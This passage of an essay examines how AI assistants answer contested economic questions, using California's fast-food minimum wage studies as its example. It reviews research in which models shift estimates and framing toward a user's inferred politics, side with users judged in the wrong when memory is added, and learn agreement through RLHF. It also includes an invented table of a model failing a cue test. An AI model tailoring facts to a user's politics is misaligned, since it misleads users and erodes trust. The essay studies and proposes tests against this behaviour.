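| Clemens and colleagues, original | QCEW | −2.7%, or −3.2% after adjusting for earlier trends |
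| Clemens and colleagues, revised, one year | QCEW; QWI | −3%; −1.5% |
| Clemens and colleagues, revised, two years | QCEW; QWI | About −3.5% in both |
| Dube, conventional | QCEW | −1.4% |
| Dube, synthetic | QCEW | −0.3% |
| Dube, 16 variants | QWI to end of 2024 | −0.6% to +1.7% |
| Reich's centre, in Fortune | Phone locations | No fall |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the choice of comparison group. In Dube's work, reweighting the comparison states shrinks the estimated loss from 1.4% to 0.3%, using the same job counts. Dube and Clemens's team both tried to adjust for California's existing trend, but the adjustment increased the estimated loss for Clemens's team and reduced it for Dube. Nobody can directly check which of them has the right counterfactual. Even if Idaho and Utah matched California well up to 2024, they may have diverged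 from it over the next two years even without the law.

In *Minimum Wages and Labor Markets in the Twin Cities*, Karabarbounis, Lise and Nath (2022) started with the synthetic method to study the minimum wage increases in Minneapolis and Saint Paul, and they found substantial job losses in restaurants, retail and health. Since the method doesn't always find that minimum wages are harmless, a reader can't dismiss Dube's result as something the method was bound to produce.

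The job counts also differ. The QCEW includes everyone whom an employer paid during the pay period containing the 12th of the month, so if a cook quits and a replacement starts within that period, it counts both people for one job. Dube found that far fewer workers left their jobs after the raise, which would reduce this double counting and make employment appear to fall. But this can't explain very much, because the share of workers leaving each quarter fell by 3 to 6 percentage points, which would lower the count by only 0.5% to 1% with two-week pay periods. Clemens's team also found a fall of about 3.5% in the QWI after two years, whereas Dube's QWI figures stop at the end of 2024, nine months after the law took effect. Losses may have grown as restaurants had time to adjust.

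Reich's finding of no fall relies on phone location data, which track jobs less directly than employers' records do. Payroll records give another check. Pandit, in a draft paper on how restaurants reacted to the law's announcement in 2023, describes a study by Sovich and Hamdi of payroll data from about 5,000 large US employers. The study found that hiring and turnover both fell and that the net effect on employment was modest.

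Earlier research gives a rough check. Economists often calculate the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in pay. Dube's conventional estimate gives −1.4 ÷ 7.5, or about −0.19. Clemens's two-year figure gives −3.5 ÷ 8, or −0.44, using the 8% rise in pay that Marginal Revolution reports. Altiorem reports a median of −0.15 across 28 US studies of restaurants, which would mean an employment loss of about 1.1% for a 7.5% rise in pay. California's minimum wage was unusually high, so the true loss could well be larger.

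All this points to a small loss, though zero is still possible. If 3.2% of the industry is 18,000 jobs, then 3.5% is just under 20,000 and 0.3% is fewer than 2,000.

### A model answer

Suppose a user asks why California's $20 minimum wage destroyed fast-food jobs. An assistant following the six steps could reply:

> California probably has slightly fewer fast-food jobs than it would have had without the law. Most estimates for the first two years range from no loss to a loss of about 3.5%, or up to 20,000 jobs, while average pay in the industry rose by 7 or 8%. A much bigger loss is unlikely, because the main studies using official job counts don't find one. It is much less certain that there was any loss at all, since the result depends on which states researchers compare with California. The best evidence for a loss comes from Jeffrey Clemens and colleagues, who found a 3.5% fall after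 two years in two official data sources. Arindrajit Dube, whose study is the best evidence against a loss, gave most weight to states that had been on a similar path to California's and found almost no difference. It's up to you whether higher pay for most workers is worth some lost jobs and more expensive meals.

Someone who asks how California raised pay without losing a single job should get the same estimates, stated with the same confidence. Supporters of the governor and of the Chamber would both learn that their side's figure, "no job loss" for the governor and 18,000 lost jobs for the Chamber, is at or near an end of the range.

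The last sentence of the answer leaves out the argument that a small fall in employment doesn't show that fast-food workers as a group were worse off. If pay rises 8% and jobs fall 3.5%, the industry's wage bill rises by about 4%. Altiorem notes that total fast-food earnings rise even under the most negative of Dube's estimates. But some workers gain while others lose their jobs, and an elasticity can't determine how to weigh those gains against those losses.

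Customers paid part of the cost too. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that restaurant prices in four Californian metropolitan areas rose 3.3 to 3.6% relative to 17 areas elsewhere. That would be about 14 cents on a $4 hamburger, compared with the governor's figure of 6 cents, though the study also covers full-service restaurants. In *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists other effects that researchers had yet to study, including working hours, closures and non-wage benefits. An assistant should mention these if the user asks whether the law was good for workers, which is a broader question than how many jobs it eliminated.

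### Whose judgement the user is getting

Two assistants could follow all six steps and still disagree, because one found Clemens's comparison more convincing and the other Dube's. A political lean could easily affect that judgment, and a user reading a calm answer with numbers in it would have no idea that the model tends to favor studies that suit one side.

Grok shows that a promise to seek the truth does not protect an assistant's answers from political slant. The *New York Times* asked it 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July 2025 xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, particularly on government and the economy, and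 about a third to the left. PolitiFact notes that xAI's changes over the 4 July weekend included an instruction to make politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. A few lines of text that most users never read could therefore shift answers about the economy, where contested causal questions are most common.

xAI has measured this itself. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, "epistemic bias" means framing factual answers in one side's favour, or giving opinions where the model should stay neutral, when testers put the same question with opposing slants. Grok 4.5 had a bias rate of 20.4%. The company deserves credit for publishing an unflattering number, but SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), released that August, has no such score.

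Other companies' models also have leans. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-played political dilemmas and had AI judges score them from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven averaged between about +25 and +39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between dilemmas that this could be chance. The judges also gave a deliberately balanced answer +15.5, so the true leans are probably smaller than the scores suggest. A model that plays a sympathetic union member may still read an employment study fairly, so the results are a reason to check causal answers for a lean but don't show that they have one.

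Defenders of verdicts reply that a verdict given with its reasons offers readers more to check than a bare list of explanations. Anyone who doubts the model answer can look up both papers, see that one gives most weight to Idaho and Utah, and decide that those states are a poor stand-in for California. They can then move their own estimate towards 3.5% without having to trust the assistant.

The reply has limits, because most people won't look anything up, and a slanted answer can consist entirely of accurate citations. If an assistant had never mentioned Dube, a reader new to the subject would have had no way to notice. Naming the best dissenting evidence helps because it gives the user something to investigate. Outsiders can do some of the checking for everyone else by asking an assistant why the law destroyed jobs, then why it didn't, and comparing the ranges it gives. If the estimate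 changes with the premise, something other than the evidence is affecting it. The federal guidance allows agencies to request this kind of paired test along with the system prompt and the sources.

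## Whether the answer should change with the user's politics, and how far it does

Good teachers find out what their students already believe and start from there, because people may learn nothing from a correct explanation that takes no account of them. An assistant can do the same. A restaurant owner who votes Republican knows what higher wages do to her costs, so an explanation of California's $20 minimum wage can begin with her payroll. A union organiser may follow it more easily if it begins with the finding that fewer workers quit after the raise.

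In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 held three-round conversations with Americans and tried to persuade them of the consensus view of academic economists. People who saw the model as politically biased were harder to persuade. The researchers fixed the conclusion in advance and told the model to choose whatever arguments, tone and style would work best, without making up evidence. Supporters of adapting answers to the user's politics want roughly this, though they presumably would not want the model to try to pass as human, as the researchers also instructed.

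Another argument comes from research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that can serve people with different values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, contrasts this with aligning every model to a "Silicon Valley default" set of preferences. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines three forms of pluralism. An Overton pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers, a steerable one can faithfully take on a particular perspective, and a distributional one gives each answer as often as a target population would. The 2026 review counts personalisation as steerable pluralism because it steers the model to one user's values.

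There are good reasons to steer answers toward the user's politics on questions of value. Whether higher pay for most workers is worth some lost jobs depends on what the user cares about, and an assistant that knows what they care about can help them think it through. But the number of jobs lost is the same whoever asks. A model that matched the distribution of American opinion on that number would only be reporting how Americans split. Users can also ask for steering openly. Someone who requests the best conservative explanation of a price rise knows the answer is one-sided, but a user doesn't know this when the assistant has guessed their politics and steered its answer to match.

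### What may change and what may not

The dispute is about which parts of an answer may change with the user's politics. An assistant may adapt its vocabulary, its examples and the order of its points, but not the direction of an effect, its size or the stated confidence. Those are claims about the economy, and a user's party is not evidence about the economy. The assistant should tell both the restaurant owner and the organiser that California's law probably reduced the state's fast-food employment by between 0 and 3.5%.

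It is not partisan sycophancy for an assistant to change the substance of its answer because of the evidence a user brings or the specific question they ask. If a user brings a payroll study that the assistant had overlooked, the assistant should revise its estimate. A statewide figure may not apply if the user wants to know about restaurants in one town.

Even the order of facts can slant an answer. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) gives the example of a speech that was well received and also contained controversial claims. Whichever fact comes second in the sentence tends to shape the reader's overall impression, even though the words are the same. Leaving out a cause does more damage, so anyone checking an assistant's answers should also record which causes each answer includes.

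A tester can check this by asking an assistant the same question in three fresh conversations, one with no cue about the user's politics, one where the user is a progressive Democrat, and one where the user is a conservative Republican. The tester then compares the direction, size, confidence and causes in each answer, ignoring the wording. The made-up results below show a model failing this test on the question of what happened to fast-food jobs in California.

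| | No cue | Progressive cue | Conservative cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Probably down | No real change | Down |
| Size | 0 to 3.5% | 0 to 0.3% | 2.3 to 3.9% |
| Confidence | Moderate | High | High |
| Causes named | The law, the state's earlier trend | The state's earlier trend | The law |

The assistant could cite a real study to each user, Dube's to the progressive and Clemens's to the conservative, so neither would find an error by looking it up. The fault appears only when someone compares the two answers. A model's answers also vary between runs of the same prompt, so a tester has to run each version several times and count only differences larger than that variation.

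Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic vary the prompt in their own tests but not who the user is. The tests therefore don't measure whether a model's answers change with the user's politics. The companies' published rules on political topics also don't cover how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

### When only the asker changes

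Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, ran a large version of the cue test on political opinions. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the main comparison, they kept the questions fixed and varied only the asker's stated identity.

Their questions came from three sources that researchers use to place models on a political scale: the Political Compass Test, a Pew Research Center quiz, and 1,540 items from Pew's surveys of Americans. They knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered the survey items, so they could calculate which party's answers a model's were closer to. They measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least shifting of responses along the answer options needed to turn one set of answers into the other.

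When the prompt gave no cue about the asker, the six models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70–77% of the 500 survey items that divided the parties most. The researchers then put a sentence in front of each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share fell to 14–43%, so all six models were closer to Republicans on most items. It rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, the share stayed close to the no-cue result, so adding an introduction does not by itself explain the shifts.

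Measured by distance, the average rightward shift was about eight times the leftward one (0.081 against 0.010). The contrast is smaller when measured by the share of items on which models sided with Democrats, which fell by 28 to 62 percentage points in the rightward shift and rose by 10 to 17 in the leftward one. The difference is most likely a ceiling effect, because a model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the items can gain at most the remaining quarter but could lose all three-quarters. Neither comparison therefore shows that models adapt more readily to Republicans.

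Törnberg and Schimmel support this reading with a correlation. The models that leaned furthest left with no cue moved furthest right for the conservative asker (r = 0.80) and moved least for the progressive one. They argue that a model with a fixed left-wing position would have resisted the conservative cue. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only six models and one that starts further left must move further to reach the same position.

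For the 30 most partisan items, they also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no cue, the models picked the Democrat-coded option 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative. When the researchers asked the models to describe the person, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. A prompt with no cue may therefore not be neutral, since a model may treat it as coming from someone on the left. The researchers acknowledge, though, that a model's stated reasons can differ from what produced its answer.

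These are mostly opinion items. Whether the government should do more for the poor has no factual answer, so a model that gives a Republican the Republican reply hasn't made a factual error. The cue "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could also be read as an instruction to answer like one, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly explains some of the shift. A cue could have a much smaller effect on a question about what a minimum wage did to jobs, because the model can base its answer on evidence.

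Timoneda's experiment gives a hint of how far answers about causes change with the user's politics, because one of its questions was whether human activity is driving serious climate change. In 7,500 conversations, scripted users revealed their views over several turns of ordinary chat, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 10. On abortion, where 10 means legal in all cases, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. On the climate, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 gave strong sceptics and strong believers answers that differed by less than 0.2 points.

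The other two models' answers changed for sceptics, in different ways. xAI's Grok 4.3 averaged 9.64 with no cue but 6.78 with strong sceptics, and about a quarter of its answers to sceptics sided with them outright. Google's Gemma 4 took a position in only about half of its answers to sceptics, but in nearly all of its answers to everyone else. Claude had a similar asymmetry on abortion, taking a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in at most 5% of its answers to any other group. A cue test that dropped refusals, or scored them as neutral, would miss these differences in how often a model takes a position.

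Most models, then, don't change their answers with the user's politics where scientists largely agree. Few economic questions have that much agreement, so answers to them probably shift more than answers about the climate and less than answers about abortion. When the direction of an effect is well established but its size is disputed, a model may well give every user the same direction but vary its estimate of the size.

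### Labels, opinions and loaded words

Users reveal their politics in several ways, and a model's answers may change little with one kind of cue but a lot with another. Fu and colleagues separated the effect of a user's stated opinion from that of a political label, which was one of nine types from a Pew study, such as "Committed Conservatives". They wrote 450 policy dilemmas on the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, each with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. Thirteen models commented on the news items for a user who gave a label, an opinion, both or neither. Three AI judges scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

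All 13 models moved towards the views they associated with the label, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The gap between the furthest right and furthest left shifts was 15.8 points for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. When the user stated an opinion but had no label, the order of the models nearly reversed. Llama's gap was 10.3 points, and Kimi moved 5.2 points against the user. Across the 13 models, susceptibility to labels and susceptibility to opinions had a correlation of −0.76, so some of the models that stereotype most would pass a test based only on stated opinions.

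Models given both cues moved much less than the sum of the cues' separate effects. When the cues conflicted, the label sometimes outweighed the other cue. Kimi and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b both moved almost 7 points to the right for a Committed Conservative who had just argued for the left-wing position. Such a user would get an answer fitted to a stereotype they had contradicted.

The most useful result for causal questions is how often the models presented one side's facts and omitted the other's. The judges flagged this in 9% of comments with no cue, 20% with a label and 28% with an opinion. The design may exaggerate all of these results, because the prompt asked for an opinion and told the model it was writing for a user with the given background. Human ratings of 100 responses also agreed only moderately with the judges' scores (r = 0.63).

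How the user phrases an opinion also affects the answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared wrong claims introduced by "I believe" and "They believe", and found considerably more sycophancy towards the first. Claiming expertise made little difference. A user who asks about "the view that greed caused the inflation" may therefore get a better answer than one who says "I think greed caused the inflation".

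In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested how loaded premises, contested terms and user biographies affected ten models' answers, which they scored on a five-point scale. Their dataset, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In the terms condition, they changed only a phrase, such as "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". In the premise condition, they built an assumption into the question. One question on immigration might mention pressure on public services and its counterpart might mention contributions to economic growth, both of which are causal claims.

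Changing the terms moved the average answer by 0.74 points, and changing the premise moved it by 1.14. The premise figure partly reflects agreement with the assumption, because the opposing questions were separate statements, not rewordings of one. But when someone asks how corporate greed caused inflation, the danger is that the assistant will agree with the assumption. In eight of the ten models, premises also had a bigger effect on free-text answers, which people normally get, than on multiple-choice ones.

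Changing only the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed models, all of them recent. Among the closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice comparisons, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did so in less than 1%.

Haiku did less well when a biography stated the user's ideology. Its answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points, close to GPT-6 Luna's 0.68, while the open models ranged from 0.83 to 1.48. Anthropic gave the same model a score of 99% for even-handedness, but that test never varies the user, so it would not detect this difference. The user's race, gender, age and education hardly changed any model's answers. Gemini produced usable answers to only 59% of the biography prompts, and failed more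 often when the user was conservative.

### What an assistant picks up over time

Few people tell an assistant which party they support, so it is more likely to infer their politics from earlier conversations. It may keep a short summary of what it knows about the user, called a memory profile. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected real histories by having 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 explain a possible US government policy on each of ten topics, including inflation, trade and taxes, with and without the student's history. The students rated how close each explanation came to their own views on a scale from 1 to 4.

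Having the history made no significant difference on average, but explanations for students whose politics the model had inferred very accurately scored a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than explanations for students whose politics it could not infer. Students judged Claude's guess at their politics to be accurate in 45% of cases and GPT-4.1 Mini's in 71%, though most of their queries had nothing to do with politics.

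That effect is modest, and choosing a policy is partly a matter of taste. An assistant that suggests a tax cut to a conservative has not misreported any fact. But Jain and colleagues also tested five models on personal advice, using cases in which readers of an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. When a memory profile was added, the share of answers that found no fault with the user rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so memory doesn't always cause this problem.

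*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a smaller study of ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, found a similar result for politics. The researchers gave ChatGPT remarks from invented users without stating their party, then asked it eight questions. The reasoning and vocabulary of the answers varied with the politics ChatGPT could infer. The answers for a neutral user most resembled those for a Democrat who used custom instructions, which fits what Törnberg and Schimmel found about prompts with no cue.

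### Why models learn to agree

The usual explanation is how companies train assistants. Human raters compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Earlier research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities, so the reward model learns to score such answers higher.

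Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how training can magnify such a preference. In an idealised version of RLHF, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability × e^(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Suppose a user states a false premise, which the model before RLHF would accept 30% of the time and correct 70% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model scores acceptance one point above correction. After training with β = 1, the model accepts the premise 0.3e ÷ (0.3e + 0.7) = 54% of the time. With β = 2, it accepts it 76% of the time.

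If the model would have accepted the premise only 1% of the time before, the same training raises this to about 3% and 7%. A model is therefore fairly safe only if it is already confident of the right answer. This could be why most of Timoneda's models did not change their answers on the climate. It is also a reason to worry about contested economic questions, since a well-calibrated model should often be unsure about them.

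Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they collected 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. On the rest, the correcting answers scored higher on average, and choosing the highest-scoring answers made the model less sycophantic.

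Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes make this bias worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. Either way, raters who like agreement will reward a model for telling Democrats that greed caused the inflation and for telling Republicans that spending did, so balancing the training set between the parties won't remove the bias.

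RLHF is probably not the only cause. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that contested terms may affect a model's answers through political associations in the text it is first trained on. If people who write "illegal immigrants" usually argue for stricter rules, a model could do the same even if no rater had rewarded it for doing so. Their experiment can't separate the effects of this initial training from those of RLHF. That would require comparing the same model at different stages of training.

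### Remedies

One remedy is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep RLHF from making a model more sycophantic. They haven't trained a model with it, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty applies only where the user's belief is false, so on a contested causal question somebody must first decide whether it is false. A penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

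Another approach is to change how the model reasons before it answers. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested six models and found that telling them not to be sycophantic helped moderately and could backfire. Having them consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and they still responded to genuine evidence. For instance, before explaining how spending caused the inflation, a model would consider how it would reply to someone who assumed that spending played no part, in effect running some of the cue test on itself.

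Giving the model political views of its own is less promising. Fu and colleagues assigned personas to five models. The personas changed where the answers started on the political scale, but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's cue then moved those answers.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, for consistency. They used pairs of topics from opposite sides of politics, such as Obama and Reagan, and rewarded the model for balanced framing and for giving real help. On the prompts about framing, they multiplied the two scores, so a balanced but empty answer received almost no reward. With about 500 training prompts for each goal, the model improved from 20.9% to 61.5% on consistency of framing and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and 76.3% on the same measures.

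Those are large gains, but the researchers varied the topic and not the user, so the training may do little to stop answers from changing with cues about the user's politics. When the evidence favours one explanation, rewarding symmetry has the same drawback as the companies' tests of even-handedness.

Companies could also change the product around the model. Jain and colleagues suggest showing users which remembered details went into an answer and letting them turn personalisation down. A system could generate a second answer without the user's history and compare the two. The comparison would be simple for a causal question, because only the direction, size, confidence and list of causes need to match.

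### An experiment on economic causes

The existing experiments come close to testing contested causal questions about the economy, but none quite does. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues included no topic on inflation, jobs or trade. Jain and colleagues asked about inflation, but they asked for policies rather than causes. Fu and colleagues covered the economy and scored how far a comment leaned politically, which doesn't show whether any estimate in it changed.

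A better experiment could start with about 100 causal questions for which economists have published estimates. Half could come from the roughly 1,000 findings on which, according to Lee and colleagues, market-oriented and interventionist outlooks predict different results. The other half should be questions on which economists largely agree. Each question would have one version with no political cue and eight with a cue. The cues would be a party label, a stated opinion, a loaded premise and a memory profile, each in a left-wing and a right-wing form. Asking each version ten times would produce 9,000 answers per model. Six models would produce 54,000, fewer than Törnberg and Schimmel collected, counting repeat runs.

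The party label should be in its own sentence, such as "I'm a conservative Republican", so that the model is less likely to treat it as an instruction to role-play as a conservative Republican. The answers should be free text, and refusals should count as results.

The experiment's result could depend on the choice of measure. According to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), most studies use a single flip rate, which is how often a model changes its answer. Suppose a model tells progressive users that California's job losses were about 1% and tells conservative users they were about 2.5%. The direction hasn't flipped, but the estimates differ by 1.5 points, which is 43% of the published range of 0 to 3.5%. Expressing each shift as a share of the published range would let researchers average results across questions about jobs, prices and wages.

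Each question should also have a version that replaces the political cue with a real study supporting one side. A model whose answer changed with neither the cue nor the study would be unresponsive to evidence as well as to politics, and training against sycophancy could easily produce such a model.

If party labels changed the estimates no more than rerunning the same prompt does, partisan sycophancy would be a small problem for economic questions, and assistants could safely adapt their wording. Shifts of a third of the published range or more would mean that the same assistant was giving supporters of the two parties different economic answers. The estimates might also stay the same while the list of causes changed with the user. Developers would then have to check for omissions, which a test of numerical accuracy can't detect.

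## How far economists agree, and whether their politics shape their findings

An assistant could give every user the same answer and still mislead them all if the economists it relied on were guessing or let their politics decide. Telling a user that most economists hold a view helps only if most of them do hold it, and if their view doesn't simply follow the party they favour. Researchers have polled economists for decades, mostly in the United States, and have tried several times to find out whether the answers follow party lines.

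### How the surveys work

The University of Chicago's business school runs the best-known poll, the Clark Center panel. Koehler used the panel's votes in his experiment on false balance. When it began in 2011, as the IGM Economic Experts Panel, the organisers chose senior professors from seven leading departments (Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Yale) and looked for a mix of ages, specialisms and political leanings. Members vote on statements about policy, using a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle. They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. The organisers publish every vote under the economist's name.

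Since September 2022, the statements have used only two words for the size of an effect, according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*. "Substantial" means large enough to make a difference that matters for the behaviour involved. "Measurable" means the direction is clear, though experts might differ over whether the effect is substantial. An economist who thinks a policy would help slightly should therefore reject a statement that it would help substantially but accept one that it would help measurably.

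Surveys of the American Economic Association, the main professional body for US economists, reach far more people. For *Consensus among Economists 2020*, Geide-Stevenson and La Parra-Perez sent 46 propositions to about 8,100 members between December 2020 and April 2021, and 1,770 (about 22%) replied. Many of the propositions were identical to ones economists had answered in 1990, 2000 and 2011, so the results show how opinion has changed. Similar surveys go back to the 1970s.

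Some of the propositions are contested causal claims, such as that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers, or that growing US inequality is due "primarily" to the global economy. The word "primarily" makes disagreement with the second claim hard to interpret, because an economist who thinks the global economy explains a third of the rise in inequality may have to disagree, along with one who thinks it explains none. Other propositions, such as that the distribution of income should be more equal, are value judgements, on which economists have no special authority.

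Members could answer "agree", "agree with provisos" or "disagree". The survey had no "uncertain" option, so its results can't show whether economists held opposing views or were unsure.

Geide-Stevenson and La Parra-Perez call a consensus strong if it passes three tests: at least two-thirds of respondents are on one side, an index of how concentrated the answers are passes a set threshold, and the split differs statistically from an even three-way split. Passing one test makes the consensus "moderate". Suppose 40% of 1,770 respondents agreed with a proposition, 25% agreed with provisos and 35% disagreed. A split that uneven would almost never arise by chance if economists were evenly divided among the three answers (the chi-square statistic is about 62, and anything above 6 is enough). The result would therefore count as a moderate consensus, even though more than a third of the respondents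 rejected the proposition. An assistant should report the percentages for each answer and omit the label.

In 2020–21, a larger share of the propositions repeated from earlier rounds had a strong consensus than before, though still no more than about a third. More economists than in the past supported policies to reduce income inequality and an active role for fiscal policy, meaning government spending and taxes. They also saw climate change as a major risk to the US economy.

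### How much they agree

In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) analysed the Clark Center panel's first 80 questions. They counted a vote as breaking with the consensus only if it took the opposite side, not if it was "uncertain". By that measure, 6% of votes broke with the consensus, and on 32 of the 80 questions none did.

Gordon and Dahl's measure of consensus is generous because it doesn't count "uncertain" votes as dissent. One statement was that the Federal Reserve's new policies of 2011 would raise economic growth by at least 1% in 2012. Of the panel, 54% disagreed, 41% were uncertain and nobody agreed, which Gordon and Dahl treated as a consensus. It would be accurate to say that no one on the panel expected the policies to do so much. But it would be wrong to say that "economists agree that the policies didn't work", because many were unsure, and an economist who expected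 the policies to add half a point to growth should also have disagreed with the statement. When Gordon and Dahl counted every vote that differed from the most common answer, including "uncertain", the share of dissenting votes rose from 6% to 30%.

Economists on the panel agreed more on questions that had been studied more. On questions with a large academic literature, the share of uncertain votes was about 25 percentage points lower than on questions with no research, and the share of opposing votes was about 8 points lower. The panel split most evenly over whether cheaper energy from fracking would significantly increase US exports of goods, with close to a third agreeing, a third disagreeing and a third unsure. Few academics had studied fracking at the time, and the question doesn't divide the parties in any obvious way.

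Gordon and Dahl conclude that evidence leads economists to agree and that prior beliefs matter mainly where there is little evidence. That is plausible, but they judged for themselves how much research each question had, and the questions with the most research may also have been the easiest. Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, point out that many of the panel's statements are textbook economics, for example that nobody can predict the stock market or that refusing a vaccine puts other people at risk. Overall agreement depends on the mix of questions and rises with the share of textbook statements, so an assistant should ignore overall agreement figures and look for a poll on the specific claim.

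Economists may agree overwhelmingly for reasons that have little to do with economic research. In 2026 the panel considered New York's plan for city-owned grocery stores with a 30% discount on basic foods. Weighted by confidence, more than 85% agreed that taxpayers would fund the vast majority of the discount because giving up profits would cover so little of it. The Clark Center's *Cheap Groceries?* calls this accounting more than economics, since American supermarkets such as Kroger make an operating profit of about 1% of sales. An assistant can give the user that figure and hardly needs to cite the vote.

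### Reading one poll

Zohran Mamdani won New York's mayoral election in November 2025 after promising to freeze rents in the city's rent-stabilised apartments, where the law already limits increases. The day after, Fortune (2025) said that economists "universally" hate rent control, citing a 2012 poll in which 2% of top economists agreed that rent-control laws had had a positive impact on the supply and quality of affordable housing. The economists were judging supply and quality, not rent control overall. An overall judgement also depends on how much someone cares about people who already have an apartment.

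A later poll, the Clark Center's *Housing in New York*, was specifically about a four-year freeze. Of the 45 members, 41 voted. The table shows each answer's votes and, in brackets, its share when votes are weighted by the economists' confidence.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freeze would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing | 3 (6%) | 6 (8%) | 32 (87%) |
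| A freeze would substantially deter private housing investment | 33 (85%) | 6 (11%) | 2 (3%) |
| Looser building rules, without a freeze, would substantially boost investment | 39 (98%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (0.4%) |

On all three statements, the panel mostly agrees, and those who don't are more often unsure than opposed. Weighting votes by confidence makes the majorities look bigger, because uncertain voters tend to report low confidence and so count for less. Without weighting, 78% rejected the first statement. Weighting is reasonable if confidence reflects knowledge, and it partly does. Gordon and Dahl found that specialists in a subject rated their confidence 0.7 points higher than other members did. But economists with doctorates from Chicago rated theirs 1.5 points higher than those from Berkeley, all else equal, and men rated theirs 0.3 points higher than women. An assistant can avoid this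 problem by giving the unweighted count.

The 32 economists in the first row rejected the claim that a freeze would substantially improve the availability of housing, which doesn't mean they all thought it would make housing harder to find. Their comments show that they had different reasons. Joseph Altonji of Yale expected the freeze to reduce the supply of apartments. Oliver Hart of Harvard wrote that what matters is increasing supply, which a freeze won't do, and his view is compatible with a freeze having no effect on availability.

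In their comments on the other statements, economists also distinguished the direction of an effect from its size. Michael Greenstone of Chicago was one of the two who disagreed that a freeze would substantially deter investment. He thought that stabilised apartments and the rest of the market affect each other, but not by very much. Darrell Duffie of Stanford, who cast the only uncertain vote on looser building rules, was sure they would increase investment but didn't know whether the increase would be substantial. A reader who saw only the votes would count both men as doubters, though neither rejected the direction of the effect.

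Some of the dissent comes from different readings of the question. Christopher Udry of Northwestern agreed that a freeze would improve availability and added that it should work in the short run. Markus Brunnermeier of Princeton disagreed, commenting "not in the long-run". They may well expect the same outcome but have answered for different time periods.

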